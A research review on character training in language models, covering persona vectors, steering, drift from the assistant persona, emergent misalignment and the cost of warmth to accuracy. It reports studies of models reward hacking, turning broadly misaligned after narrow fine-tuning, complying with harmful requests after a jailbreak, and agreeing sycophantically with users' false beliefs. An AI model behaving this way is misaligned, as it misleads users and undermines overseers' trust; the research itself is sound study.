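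Whether the drop is a failure depends on what the developer wanted. A sarcastic person who writes a plain email for their employer hasn't lost their character. One might expect warmth to carry over more than sarcasm, for example in the wording of an email with bad news, but we can't tell from the averages whether it did.

The result is compatible with shallow character but doesn't establish it. In a tool-using task, the model's turn starts with the structured text of a tool call and the email body comes later, so the model never writes the kind of opening that training had made characterful. The persona would fade this way if it depended on that opening, but it would also fade if training had made it show at every position of a chat reply and nowhere else. Measuring KL along the emails and along the chat replies would help to distinguish these explanations.

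### Traits that carry over to new tasks

Other work found better transfer, though for different kinds of trait. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to be cautious with money and other resources. Their constitutions, like those of Maiya and colleagues, describe the trait in the first person, but they also specify exactly how cautious to be. The agent should take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5. Each model wrote its own replies to open-ended situations and was trained to match the probabilities given by a copy with the constitution in its prompt.

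Dhoot and colleagues then tested four changes to the form of the decision. They buried the choice in a larger piece of work, had the model act on it through a tool call, replaced numerical probabilities with words, and removed the list of options. Averaged over these changes, the best character-trained version of the smaller Qwen model made the intended choice 90% of the time, and the best version of the larger one did so 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the original multiple-choice format did so only 46% to 57% of the time. They had apparently learned the format along with the preference, because without the list of options they often fell back on their training template and staked the whole budget on the gamble.

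For both Gemma models, training on the benchmark worked as well as character training or better. The Qwen figures also need to be read with some care, because Dhoot and colleagues report the best of twelve constitutions, and both Qwen models leaned further towards the cautious choice before any training. Distillation then changed them less than it changed the Gemma models, which fits Lambert's remark about Qwen.

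The difference in traits may explain the contrast with the emails. Risk aversion shows in which option a model picks, while a persona like the poetic one shows in the wording, and a model can keep its preferences while writing in a different style. The training data also differed. Dhoot and colleagues included scenarios about agents, whereas the distillation data for the eleven personas were single chat exchanges. Anthropic reports that fairly simple additions to the training data, such as tool definitions that the model never uses, improved the results of its alignment training for Claude. A wider variety of formats in character training might therefore close some of the email gap.

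Trained traits seem to carry over to new topics much more easily than to new formats. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five assistants to give flattering or unsafe answers on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. Flattery carried over almost completely, so a model that flattered the user in most of its answers about law did so about as often on finance or sport. Unsafe advice carried over less, but its rate on other subjects could still be predicted from its rate on the training subject.

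Mukherjee and colleagues also found that unsafe advice spread less when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects. For flattery, the choice of layers made hardly any difference. All of the tests used the question-and-answer format the model trained on, so they show how a trait spreads across subjects within that format. The personas in the email replication might have done well on these tests too.

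### Opposing prompts and longer conversations

*Side Effects of Character Training* tested trained personas under a different kind of pressure, giving the released Qwen versions of the loving, sarcastic and misaligned personas each a system prompt that described one of the three. Instead of using the classifier, it had other models compare pairs of replies to moral dilemmas and pick the one that better fitted a given constitution. For the loving constitution, the trained persona explained 95% of the variation in scores, and the system prompt explained the rest. Training explained 71% for sarcasm and 43% for misalignment.

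A subtle trait thus held up better than a conspicuous one, which is evidence against the idea that only conspicuous styles survive pressure. But the prompts may have been weak. When *Side Effects of Character Training* gave the untrained Qwen model the loving constitution as a system prompt, the effect was small, and a prompt that barely changes an untrained model will not explain much of the variation in trained ones. The original assistant may also already be close to the loving persona, so training would reinforce the model's defaults.

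In the pairwise scores, the sarcastic model came out as more misaligned than the model trained to be misaligned. A classifier that has to choose one persona per reply can label both models' replies correctly and still miss that the two behave alike on some questions.

A persona can also drift slowly over a conversation, which a single "Tell me more" can't show. *OSPD* (2026) measured consistency over 10 to 60 turns in models that had a short description of their character in the context. The score fell from 82 to 60 with supervised training, from 86 to 74 with multi-turn reinforcement learning, and from 88 to 83 with on-policy self-distillation, the method the paper is named after. That method trains on conversations of up to 40 turns that the model writes itself, and *OSPD* attributes the slower decline to practice at recovering from small lapses. The explanation is plausible, but the description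 stays in the context throughout, so the scores reflect both how well a model follows a prompt and what training has put into its weights.

### Larger models and other recipes

Maiya and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, citing computing costs. An informal replication on a personal blog, *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, applied the method to Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, focusing on the sycophantic persona. The smaller model came to agree with a user who believed the Earth was flat, while the larger one praised the user's curiosity but kept to the facts.

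The blog also used a test devised by Maiya and colleagues, in which each model adopts one of two traits without naming it and another model judges which it chose. After training, the 70B model's ranking of 144 traits still correlated with its original ranking at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the 8B model. The test covered only one persona, used 2,000 comparisons per model rather than the original study's 25,000, and relied on an 8B model as the judge. The results suggest that larger models may be harder to reshape, at least with this recipe and amount of data. They also raise the possibility that a large model picks up a persona's manner more readily than its judgements.

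The blog's author then replaced DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and the 8B model's replies became shorter and repeatedly began with phrases like "A bold ...". The author concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise the teacher's style rather than judge character. A stronger KL penalty and a different starting point removed the stock phrases, but also the sycophancy. The result shows that trait training can settle on a stock opening, as refusal training does. However, this was a single informal experiment, and the original DPO recipe did not produce the same pattern there.

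Warmth and curiosity themselves have been studied less. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, another personal replication on Llama 3.1 8B, trained a warm counsellor, a curious scientist and three other characters. Across all five, prompts designed to break the character succeeded 65% of the time before training and 35% after. These figures are only a rough guide, because the author doesn't describe the scoring in much detail and stopped after 47 of a planned 440 training runs because of the cost.

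## Can a trait be fixed before the first token and still show throughout the reply?

The persona tests score finished text, so they can show that a trait is present but not how the model produces it. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A trait could be present in the activations before the first token of the reply and still affect every sentence. Training might have changed the weights so that they shift the activations in the same direction at every token. The model might also determine the kind of reply while processing the prompt, then use that result for later tokens through attention, which lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens.

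Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe an experiment in which Claude was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. It wrote one ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break, and attention carried it forward while Claude wrote the words before it. A reply's tone might likewise be set before the first token and carried forward by attention.

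### Finding the direction of a trait

Most work on traits inside the network uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025. (This is not the Chen who trained new output heads.) Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the standard recipe. They tell a model to show a trait in one set of replies, $D^+$, and to avoid it in another, $D^-$. For each reply $x$ they average the activations at layer $\ell$ over all the tokens to get $h_\ell(x)$, and then subtract one set's mean from the other's:

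$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and warm replies averaged (3, 1) while cold ones averaged (1, 1). The persona vector is the difference, (2, 0), so only the first number varies with warmth. Researchers measure the warmth of a new activation by projecting it onto this direction, which here means taking its first number. They steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector. Adding half of it turns (2.5, 4) into (3.5, 4).

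The recipe averages over the reply's tokens, so it discards position. If warm and cold replies differed by 10 units at each of the first five of 100 tokens and not at all afterwards, the average difference would be 0.5, the same as if they differed by 0.5 at every token. Steering doesn't recover the position, because Zeng and colleagues add the vector at every new token. A steered reply that stays sarcastic to the end shows that the direction can produce sarcasm at any position, but not that training produces it that way.

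Zeng and colleagues extracted vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They steered the models at increasing strengths and had a judge model score the replies from 0 to 100. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds 10 points or less. Empathy was natural in both models, and so was curiosity, which they tested as a trait of agents working on tasks. The traits that gained the most were ones that developers train against or at least don't want, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

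Steering hardly moves empathy, but that doesn't show the trait is deeply rooted. Empathy starts above 70, so it has little room to rise, and the test used only positive steering strengths. A model could have the judge's maximum empathy score and still lose its empathy quickly if someone subtracted the vector.

### Reading the trait before the reply starts

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used persona vectors to predict a chatbot's personality from its system prompt. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the user had written anything, and projected it onto the vectors for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To check the resulting scores, they had another model write 25 system prompts for each trait that asked for the trait at levels from 1 to 5.

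The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. The share was a little over half for encouragement and sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination. The activations therefore contain much of the information about the requested tone before the reply begins.

Karny and colleagues compared the scores with what the prompts asked for, not with the warmth of the replies that followed. A prompt asking for great empathy contains many words about empathy, and the activation may partly reflect those words. They also chose the layer that gave the best average fit on these same prompts, which inflates the reported fit. Shorter prompts with the same meaning gave larger scores, which suggests the scores depend on more than the trait.

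Even a perfect prediction from the prompt would not mean that the first tokens determine the trait in the rest of the reply. Suppose a prompt raises the chance that any given sentence is warm from 50% to 90%, and the sentences are otherwise independent. Someone who could read that 90% from the activations could predict how warm the reply was likely to be. But each sentence could still be warm or not, so in a ten-sentence reply each would hold a tenth of the trait information.

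### Replacing the activations at the assistant header

A stronger test changes the activations before the reply and checks whether the behaviour changes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* includes such a test on models with newly trained habits. One of these models had learned to mention goblins whatever the question. OpenAI had reported a similar habit in its own models, where creature metaphors rewarded under a "nerdy" prompt had spread to other personas.

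The study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each combination of 15 system prompts and four behaviours, which produced 120 models. Some behaviours spread to nearly every prompt, while others appeared only with the prompt used in training. The researchers then ran the fine-tuned models on a prompt and replaced the activations at one layer with those from the model before fine-tuning. They did this either at the system prompt and the tokens that open the user's turn, or at the assistant header.

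In the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which had picked up the goblin habit broadly, replacing the header activations reduced the habit substantially, while replacing the system prompt activations did little. The results were reversed in models whose goblin habit had stayed tied to the training prompt. For reward hacking, where a model writes code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones, replacing the header activations had the larger effect in most models. The effects were largest in the middle layers.

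The fine-tuned weights still processed every token of the reply after the replacement, so the habit would have survived if those weights could produce it alone. At least part of it must therefore have depended on what the model computed before its first word, at the same tokens where refusal researchers found a readable signal of harm. Because a goblin can appear anywhere in a reply, this is good evidence that something fixed before the first token can show later in the reply.

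The test doesn't show how the effect reaches the later tokens. They may draw on the header throughout the reply, or the header may shape only the opening, which the rest then follows. Replacing the activations also gives the later layers a mixture of old and new inputs that did not occur in training, which may cause some of the loss.

The default persona also seems to influence where a habit spreads. The study measured how far each training prompt moved the activation at the last token before the reply from its usual value with no system prompt. The further a prompt moved the activation, the more the learned behaviour stayed with that prompt (correlation 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). In one experiment, the researchers first trained a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default. When they then trained sycophancy under the same prompt, it spread much more widely. The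 gap between the sycophancy rate under that prompt and under others fell from 26.0 points to 5.6.

### One shift at every token

Beckmann and Butlin point out that fine-tuning can amount to steering. LoRA, a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Training can make these weights add the same vector $b$ to the activations at every token of any text. If $b$ points along an existing persona vector, the fine-tuned model behaves as if someone were steering it permanently.

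The simplest case is a shift in the final activation $h$, just before the output head $W$. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the token scores become

$$W(h + b) = Wh + Wb$$

The term $Wb$ does not depend on the text, so it changes each word's score by a fixed amount at every position. Raising the scores of warm words by 0.2 is enough to make a model slightly warmer throughout, even though it still continues a cold opening in a cold tone.

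Such a trait is spread over all positions, but a single vector, $b$, describes it, and anyone with access to the activations could remove it by subtracting $b$. A change spread along the whole reply therefore doesn't guarantee that the trait would resist pressure.

A shift in the middle layers affects words less uniformly, because the later layers process it along with everything else. Beckmann and Butlin cite steering experiments in which the effect peaked in a narrow band of central layers and was close to nothing in the last ones. They take this to mean that persona vectors act as switches that affect what the later layers compute. A constant push towards warmth could then raise the probability of "sorry" after bad news and of "congratulations" after good news. This kind of push may also ease a difficulty with Young's analysis of training, in which the changes that different texts require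 could cancel out. A condolence and a compliment require different changes in wording, but the change in the middle layers may be much the same.

There is some direct evidence that fine-tuning leaves a shift of this kind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after training on a narrow subject. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text similar in format and content to the training data. The shift was therefore present even on text unrelated to the training. Narrow training may exaggerate the effect, though, and the paper warns that such models might be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat-tuning. Character training uses varied prompts but a single persona, so it probably falls between narrow training and chat-tuning.

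### How firmly does training hold the default persona?

If training places a persona at one position in activation space, a conversation might move it away. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. After removing replies that did not express the role, they averaged each role's activations over all reply tokens.

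In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the ordinary assistant. Reviewers and consultants were at the end most like the assistant, and ghosts and bards were at the other. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when answering normally minus its average activation over the roles it had fully taken on.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end while helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Most of the drift may therefore come from the simulated users'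 later messages, with the model's own earlier replies mattering less.

The user can also bring the persona back. In one conversation, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) got Qwen to play an information broker dealing in insider tips. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range. Qwen had complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in about half of the samples. This partial recovery depended on a change in what the user asked for, so it does not show that Qwen would have returned to its usual persona partway through a reply.

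Drifting from the assistant persona did not make the models cold. Qwen told an increasingly isolated user "I will be with you forever", which is if anything too warm. Closeness to the assistant persona does not measure warmth, so a developer who monitored only this axis could miss a reply that was brisk but otherwise typical of an assistant.

To hold the persona in place, Lu and colleagues limited the activations along the axis. At each token and at several neighbouring layers, they replaced the activation $h$ with

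$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of the activation $h$ along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and $h$ is at 7, nothing changes. If $h$ is at 3, the formula adds two units to bring it up to 5. The formula doesn't change any part of $h$ that lies off the axis.

With the best settings, the model gave nearly 60% fewer harmful replies when prompts assigned it a harmful persona, and its overall performance on four benchmarks, including one of emotional intelligence, did not drop. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. In a replay of the conversation with the isolated user, the limited model still offered support but suggested connecting with other people.

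Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its default persona. That fits the idea that a trait can be present at every token but easy to move. Because they averaged activations over whole replies, they could not tell whether drift begins at the first token or later. They also did not test reasoning models or the largest commercial systems.

### Moving a persona is easier than removing it

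A trait that a model picks up easily may still be hard to remove. This has happened in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning.

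Nadaf had the model process the same reply twice, once after a prompt that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that presents the speaker as cautious. The usual method compares replies with and without the trait, which also differ in their words. Here the words are identical, so any difference in the activations must come from who the model takes the speaker to be. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf reduced these differences to four main directions. The four sets of directions overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would, which suggests that the four areas share a persona.

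Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad data while removing the shared directions from its activations. The model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and never after fine-tuning without these directions. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

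So far this agrees with the Assistant Axis results, since a few directions present before training were enough to change the model's whole character. But once fine-tuning had made the model misaligned, three different attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights failed. In the clearest case, the disposition returned inside the directions that the edit had cleared. Blocking the directions during training also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

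Nadaf's study covers one model of moderate size and no traits like warmth, but it suggests that a simple change need not be fragile. Being able to add a trait with a vector is weak evidence of whether someone can later remove it by changing the weights.

### Did pretraining supply the character?

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model would explain how such a small change can affect every sentence. If post-training only has to select a warm character, the change can be small, because the language model already learned in detail how warm people write during pretraining.

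In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. The language of a reply shows from the first word to the last, and here the model learned which language to use without training on any position in such a reply.

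This account also explains why the purpose of a behaviour matters. Training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user's prompt asks for it. Marks and colleagues reason that writing insecure code on request is no evidence of a malicious character.

Work on pretraining gives their account some support. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from such early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts its strength.

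That may be too strong. An early vector can push a finished model towards evil or sycophancy even if post-training used a different direction. The earliest vectors were also quite different from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Humour, one of the four traits studied, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Marks and colleagues also caution that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make carry-over look more common than it is.

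If post-training does select a character, a stronger selection makes that character more resistant to pressure. Suppose training has moved the odds that the speaker is warm rather than cold from 1:1 to 99:1. A brisk opening that a cold speaker is five times as likely to write lowers the odds to about 20:1, and the reply will probably stay warm. An insult that a cold speaker is 1,000 times as likely to write lowers them to about 1:10, and the reply will probably turn cold. The same character would stay warm throughout an ordinary reply and recover from a mild slip, but not from a severe one.

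### Playing a character and representing its beliefs as true

Another way to judge how deeply a persona affects a model is to check whether it changes what the model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models historical personas such as Charles Darwin. They then tested false statements that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

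They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, and scaled its output to average 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. They also presented a claim as the model's own, told the model that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often it stood by the claim. In a third test, they checked whether the model relied on the claim when answering a related question. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with a misaligned model for comparison.

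| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models in the first row answered in character 98.4% of the time when asked about their name, birthplace and era, but the probe still placed the character's false beliefs almost where it had before. A persona can evidently shape almost everything a model writes about itself and hardly change what the model represents as true.

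Sturgeon and colleagues used Maiya and colleagues' method of character training, and it changed more than the style of the replies. The models defended the persona's beliefs about as often as the misaligned model defended its own claims, although the probe shifted less than half as much. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the shift was 0.089 and the models stood by 41.6% of the claims. This is some evidence against the view that character training only adds a tone to every token.

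The comparison isn't quite even, because the shift of 0.28 comes from statements about historical atrocities, the kind that moved furthest in the misaligned models, and the personas' statements were unrelated to these. The models in the first two rows also had a system prompt describing the persona during the tests, so the training did not have to produce the character alone. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The test has no obvious equivalent for warmth, since a kind reply and a curt one can be based on the same facts. It applies more directly to candour, which depends on the model saying what it represents as true.

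## Do warmth, candour and curiosity differ in where they show?

A refusal nearly always starts at the first token, but a trait may have no fixed position. Warm wording can appear in any sentence, while candour may depend on the one sentence that delivers bad news, and curiosity may depend on a question at the end.

### One reply, sentence by sentence

Suppose a user writes, "After six years I've finished my novel, and I'm sending it to agents on Monday. Here's the first chapter. Is it ready?" The table annotates an invented reply from a model that is warm, candid and curious.

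| Sentence | Warmth | Candour | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six years is a long time to stay with one book, and the care shows. | Strong | Still open, since a flatterer could begin this way | None |
| 2. I don't think the chapter is ready for Monday, though. | Only in the softened wording | The model commits itself here | None |
| 3. The story really starts on page nine, and many agents will stop before then. | Hardly any | Follows from sentence 2 | None |
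| 4. You could cut most of the first eight pages without losing anything. | Slight ("you could") | Follows from sentence 2 | None |
| 5. The kitchen scene is the best thing here, so leave that alone. | Strong, and a fresh choice | Slight, since the praise could be inflated | None |
| 6. What made you tell it from the brother's side? | Some | None | All of it |

A cold model could have written sentences 2 and 3 almost word for word, and a flatterer could have written 1, 5 and 6.

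### Warmth throughout, but unevenly

Warmth training should therefore slightly change the model's predictions at many token positions, with larger changes wherever a sentence could begin with sympathy or encouragement. Whether the model stays warm after a cold opening depends on persistence. This is an inference, because the published KL curves cover refusals, general assistant behaviour and reasoning, but not warmth.

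There is better evidence on where finished assistants express warmth. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had people label the phrases in supportive replies to Reddit posts using ten kinds of move, such as validating a feeling or giving advice. One template fitted 83% to 90% of the replies from three language models and 40% of those from human writers. The models began by paraphrasing the problem and validating the feeling, sometimes after a line of sympathy, and then gave advice and information. Many replies went on to offer more encouragement and advice. In a larger sample with newer models, where a language model did the labelling, the template fitted 60% to 83% of model replies and 6% of human ones.

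In the first sample, the template's opening and first run of advice covered 50–60% of a matching reply. Adding the later rounds raised coverage to 85–92%, so the models often returned to validation or encouragement well after the opening. But the validation and encouragement came in blocks, separated by plainer advice. The ten-sentence model of persistence would not capture a habit of returning to kindness after several neutral sentences.

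The marking covers what a phrase does, not how gently the model words it, so it probably understates the warmth of the advice. It also doesn't compare the assistants with their base models, so we can't tell from it which of these blocks come from training.

An older experiment suggests that steering only the first token doesn't sustain a style through a reply. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered a 7-billion-parameter model towards a language, a level of formality or a level of safety. First-token steering generally failed, except for safe and formal replies, which the model already wrote by default. In one attempt to get Italian, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate". Steering that started strong and faded to zero by the end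 of the reply worked much better.

Informality is the closest of these properties to warmth, and it also needed more than steering at the first token. This is only weak evidence about warmth, because a whole warm sentence gives the model far more to continue from than one steered token does.

### Candour and the sentence that commits the model

When a user asks a direct question, candour should behave much like refusal. Suppose that in 60% of replies, the model tells the novelist that the chapter isn't ready. It stands by that verdict in 98% of those replies, and when it has said the chapter is ready, it takes that back 5% of the time. If a reply scores 1 for ending up honest and 0 otherwise, the second sentence, which gives the verdict, holds about 87% of the trait information. The calculation is the same as for the first word of a refusal, but the verdict comes about twenty tokens later,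 after a compliment that fits either answer.

KL should then spike where the verdict starts and be low afterwards. If someone started the model's reply with "Yes, it's ready", the model would probably go on to justify that. This is again an inference, and it covers only candour about something the user asked. If the novelist had asked for help with a cover letter, the model could raise the problem with the chapter in any sentence, and it would not have left the problem out until the reply ended.

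The closest measurement is in *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026), which studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In each test conversation, the user shares a personal worry or connection and then suggests a wrong answer to a science question that the model can normally answer. Duszenko cut off the model's private reasoning before and after each sentence, generated 20 continuations from each point, and compared the share that reached the right answer. A sentence counted as an anchor if it lowered this share by at least 50 percentage points.

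A strong anchor appeared in 87% of the reasoning traces that ended in agreement with the user, compared with 13% of those that reached the right answer. The sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way into the reasoning. In one example, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village and wrongly suggests that tidal waves are the answer. The model favours the right answer until its fifth sentence, where it mentions the village and switches.

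The counts don't fit the expected pattern of one early commitment well, although this example appears to. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors from 101 sycophantic traces, or about 14 per trace. Accuracy can fall by 50 points at most twice unless it recovers in between, so the models must have changed course many times, or the count must include something else. If they did change course that often, candour in these models is less like refusal than the example suggests.

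Duszenko also concludes that the prompt doesn't determine the sycophancy. A classifier reading the activations at the end of the prompt was right 55% to 68% of the time, compared with 73% to 78% at the anchor across the four models and 50% for guessing. In the smallest model, the classifier already had about two thirds of its advantage over guessing before the reasoning began, so the prompt may well matter more than Duszenko thinks.

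All four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and answered multiple-choice questions, and the anchors are in their reasoning rather than in the visible reply. When a model reasons first, that reasoning may determine whether the reply is candid before the visible text begins, and a KL curve for the visible reply alone would not show this.

### Curiosity and the end of the reply

Curiosity shows in occasional acts, and a question to the user often comes last. After its final piece of advice, a model either ends its turn or starts another sentence. Suppose the base model would stop there 95% of the time and ask a question otherwise, and training has raised the chance of a question to 30%. The KL divergence at that single position is

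$$0.7\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.95} + 0.3\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05} \approx 0.32 \text{ nats}$$

That is a clear spike in any one reply. But replies differ in length, and if the spike is equally likely to fall at any of 100 positions, it adds only about 0.003 nats to the average at each one. A model that had become six times as likely to ask a question could therefore look unchanged on an averaged curve after the opening of its replies.

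This is also inference, because the available counts show how often assistants ask questions but not where in the reply. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first sample, only 1% to 11% of each model's replies contained a question, and their template doesn't include one. In longer conversations, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, found questions in 25% to 34% of the models' turns and 42% of human supporters' turns. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old. The questions also served to support someone in distress, and a supporter can ask how someone is feeling without being very curious.

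### A persona's voice and its conduct

Warmth shows mostly in how a model sounds, while candour shows partly in what it does. Personascope (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, using 30 tests graded by another model. Persona adoption measures how far a model claims to be a character and keeps up the claim under pressure. Value drift measures how far the character changes the model's behaviour on prompts about harm and morality. The table gives both scores, from 0 to 1, for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain.

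| How the researchers induced the persona | Persona adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to special tags, with the tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with only the name | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also asks for answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The model with only the name in its prompt adopted the persona more fully than the fine-tuned one, but its behaviour drifted less than half as much. Most other combinations of model and persona also scored high on adoption and low on drift. Spiral, a persona people had found in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 on adoption and still refused all 40 harmful requests, in one case entirely in its own peculiar voice.

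The Voldemort model that learned from examples in its prompt introduced itself as Tom Riddle. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it dropped the persona's voice and gave a stock refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." A trained refusal opening can apparently override a persona that shapes the model's other replies, which is some evidence that the refusal and the persona depend on different parts of what the model has learned.

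However, value drift counts only movement towards harm, and five of its six components measure refusals or answers to moral questions. Marie Curie, the harmless comparison persona, scores near zero largely because of how the measure is defined. A persona that made the model less frank about a bad novel wouldn't register. Most combinations had only eight samples per test, and the results depended heavily on the tests' wording. One score fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one.

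Dhoot and colleagues judged their risk-averse models by conduct alone. For a gamble with payoff $X$, they compute the guaranteed sum that the ideal agent would value equally:

$$\mathrm{CE}(X) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha X}\right]$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38. The agent should therefore take a certain $39 over the coin flip but refuse a certain $37.

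On choices close to this line, the trained version of the largest Gemma model was too cautious every time. It had learned to prefer safety but not how much weight to give it. Candour could go wrong in the same way if a model trained to give unwelcome verdicts learned to give them about good chapters too. That model would get a perfect candour score on a test that used only bad chapters.

### Training warmth can cost candour

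The three traits also interact. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on the results, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o itself. The rewriting instructions, which appear in a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), rule out most greetings, limit filler words such as "Oh" and ask for few additions. This left little room for a stock opening, so much of the warmth had to go into the wording.

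The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. But the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models.

Three of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten to be cold and concise. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the mistakes. A system prompt asking for warmth had a smaller and less consistent effect than training. The study scored whole replies. All its questions had checkable answers, so it doesn't directly cover matters of judgement like the novelist's chapter.

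In the study's illustration, the warm model's lack of candour shows in its second sentence. Replying to a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat, it sympathises first and then agrees. The original model opens by saying there may be a misunderstanding. Perhaps the sympathetic sentence makes agreement the natural continuation, which would be the refusal mechanism running in reverse. But in an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web summary of the study, a warm model asked whether coughing prevents heart attacks starts by calling it "an interesting response". It does this without a sympathetic sentence first, so such an opening can't be the whole explanation. Training may also have changed the kind of speaker the model writes as, and people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others.

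A smaller study, *The Alignment Floor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It gave two models system prompts describing different personalities and counted how often they agreed with false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed 15% of the time under nearly every prompt. Amazon's Nova Lite agreed 30% of the time with no persona, 35% with a warm and cooperative one, 45% with a curious and creative one, 50% with a bold and enthusiastic one, and only 5% with a sceptical one.

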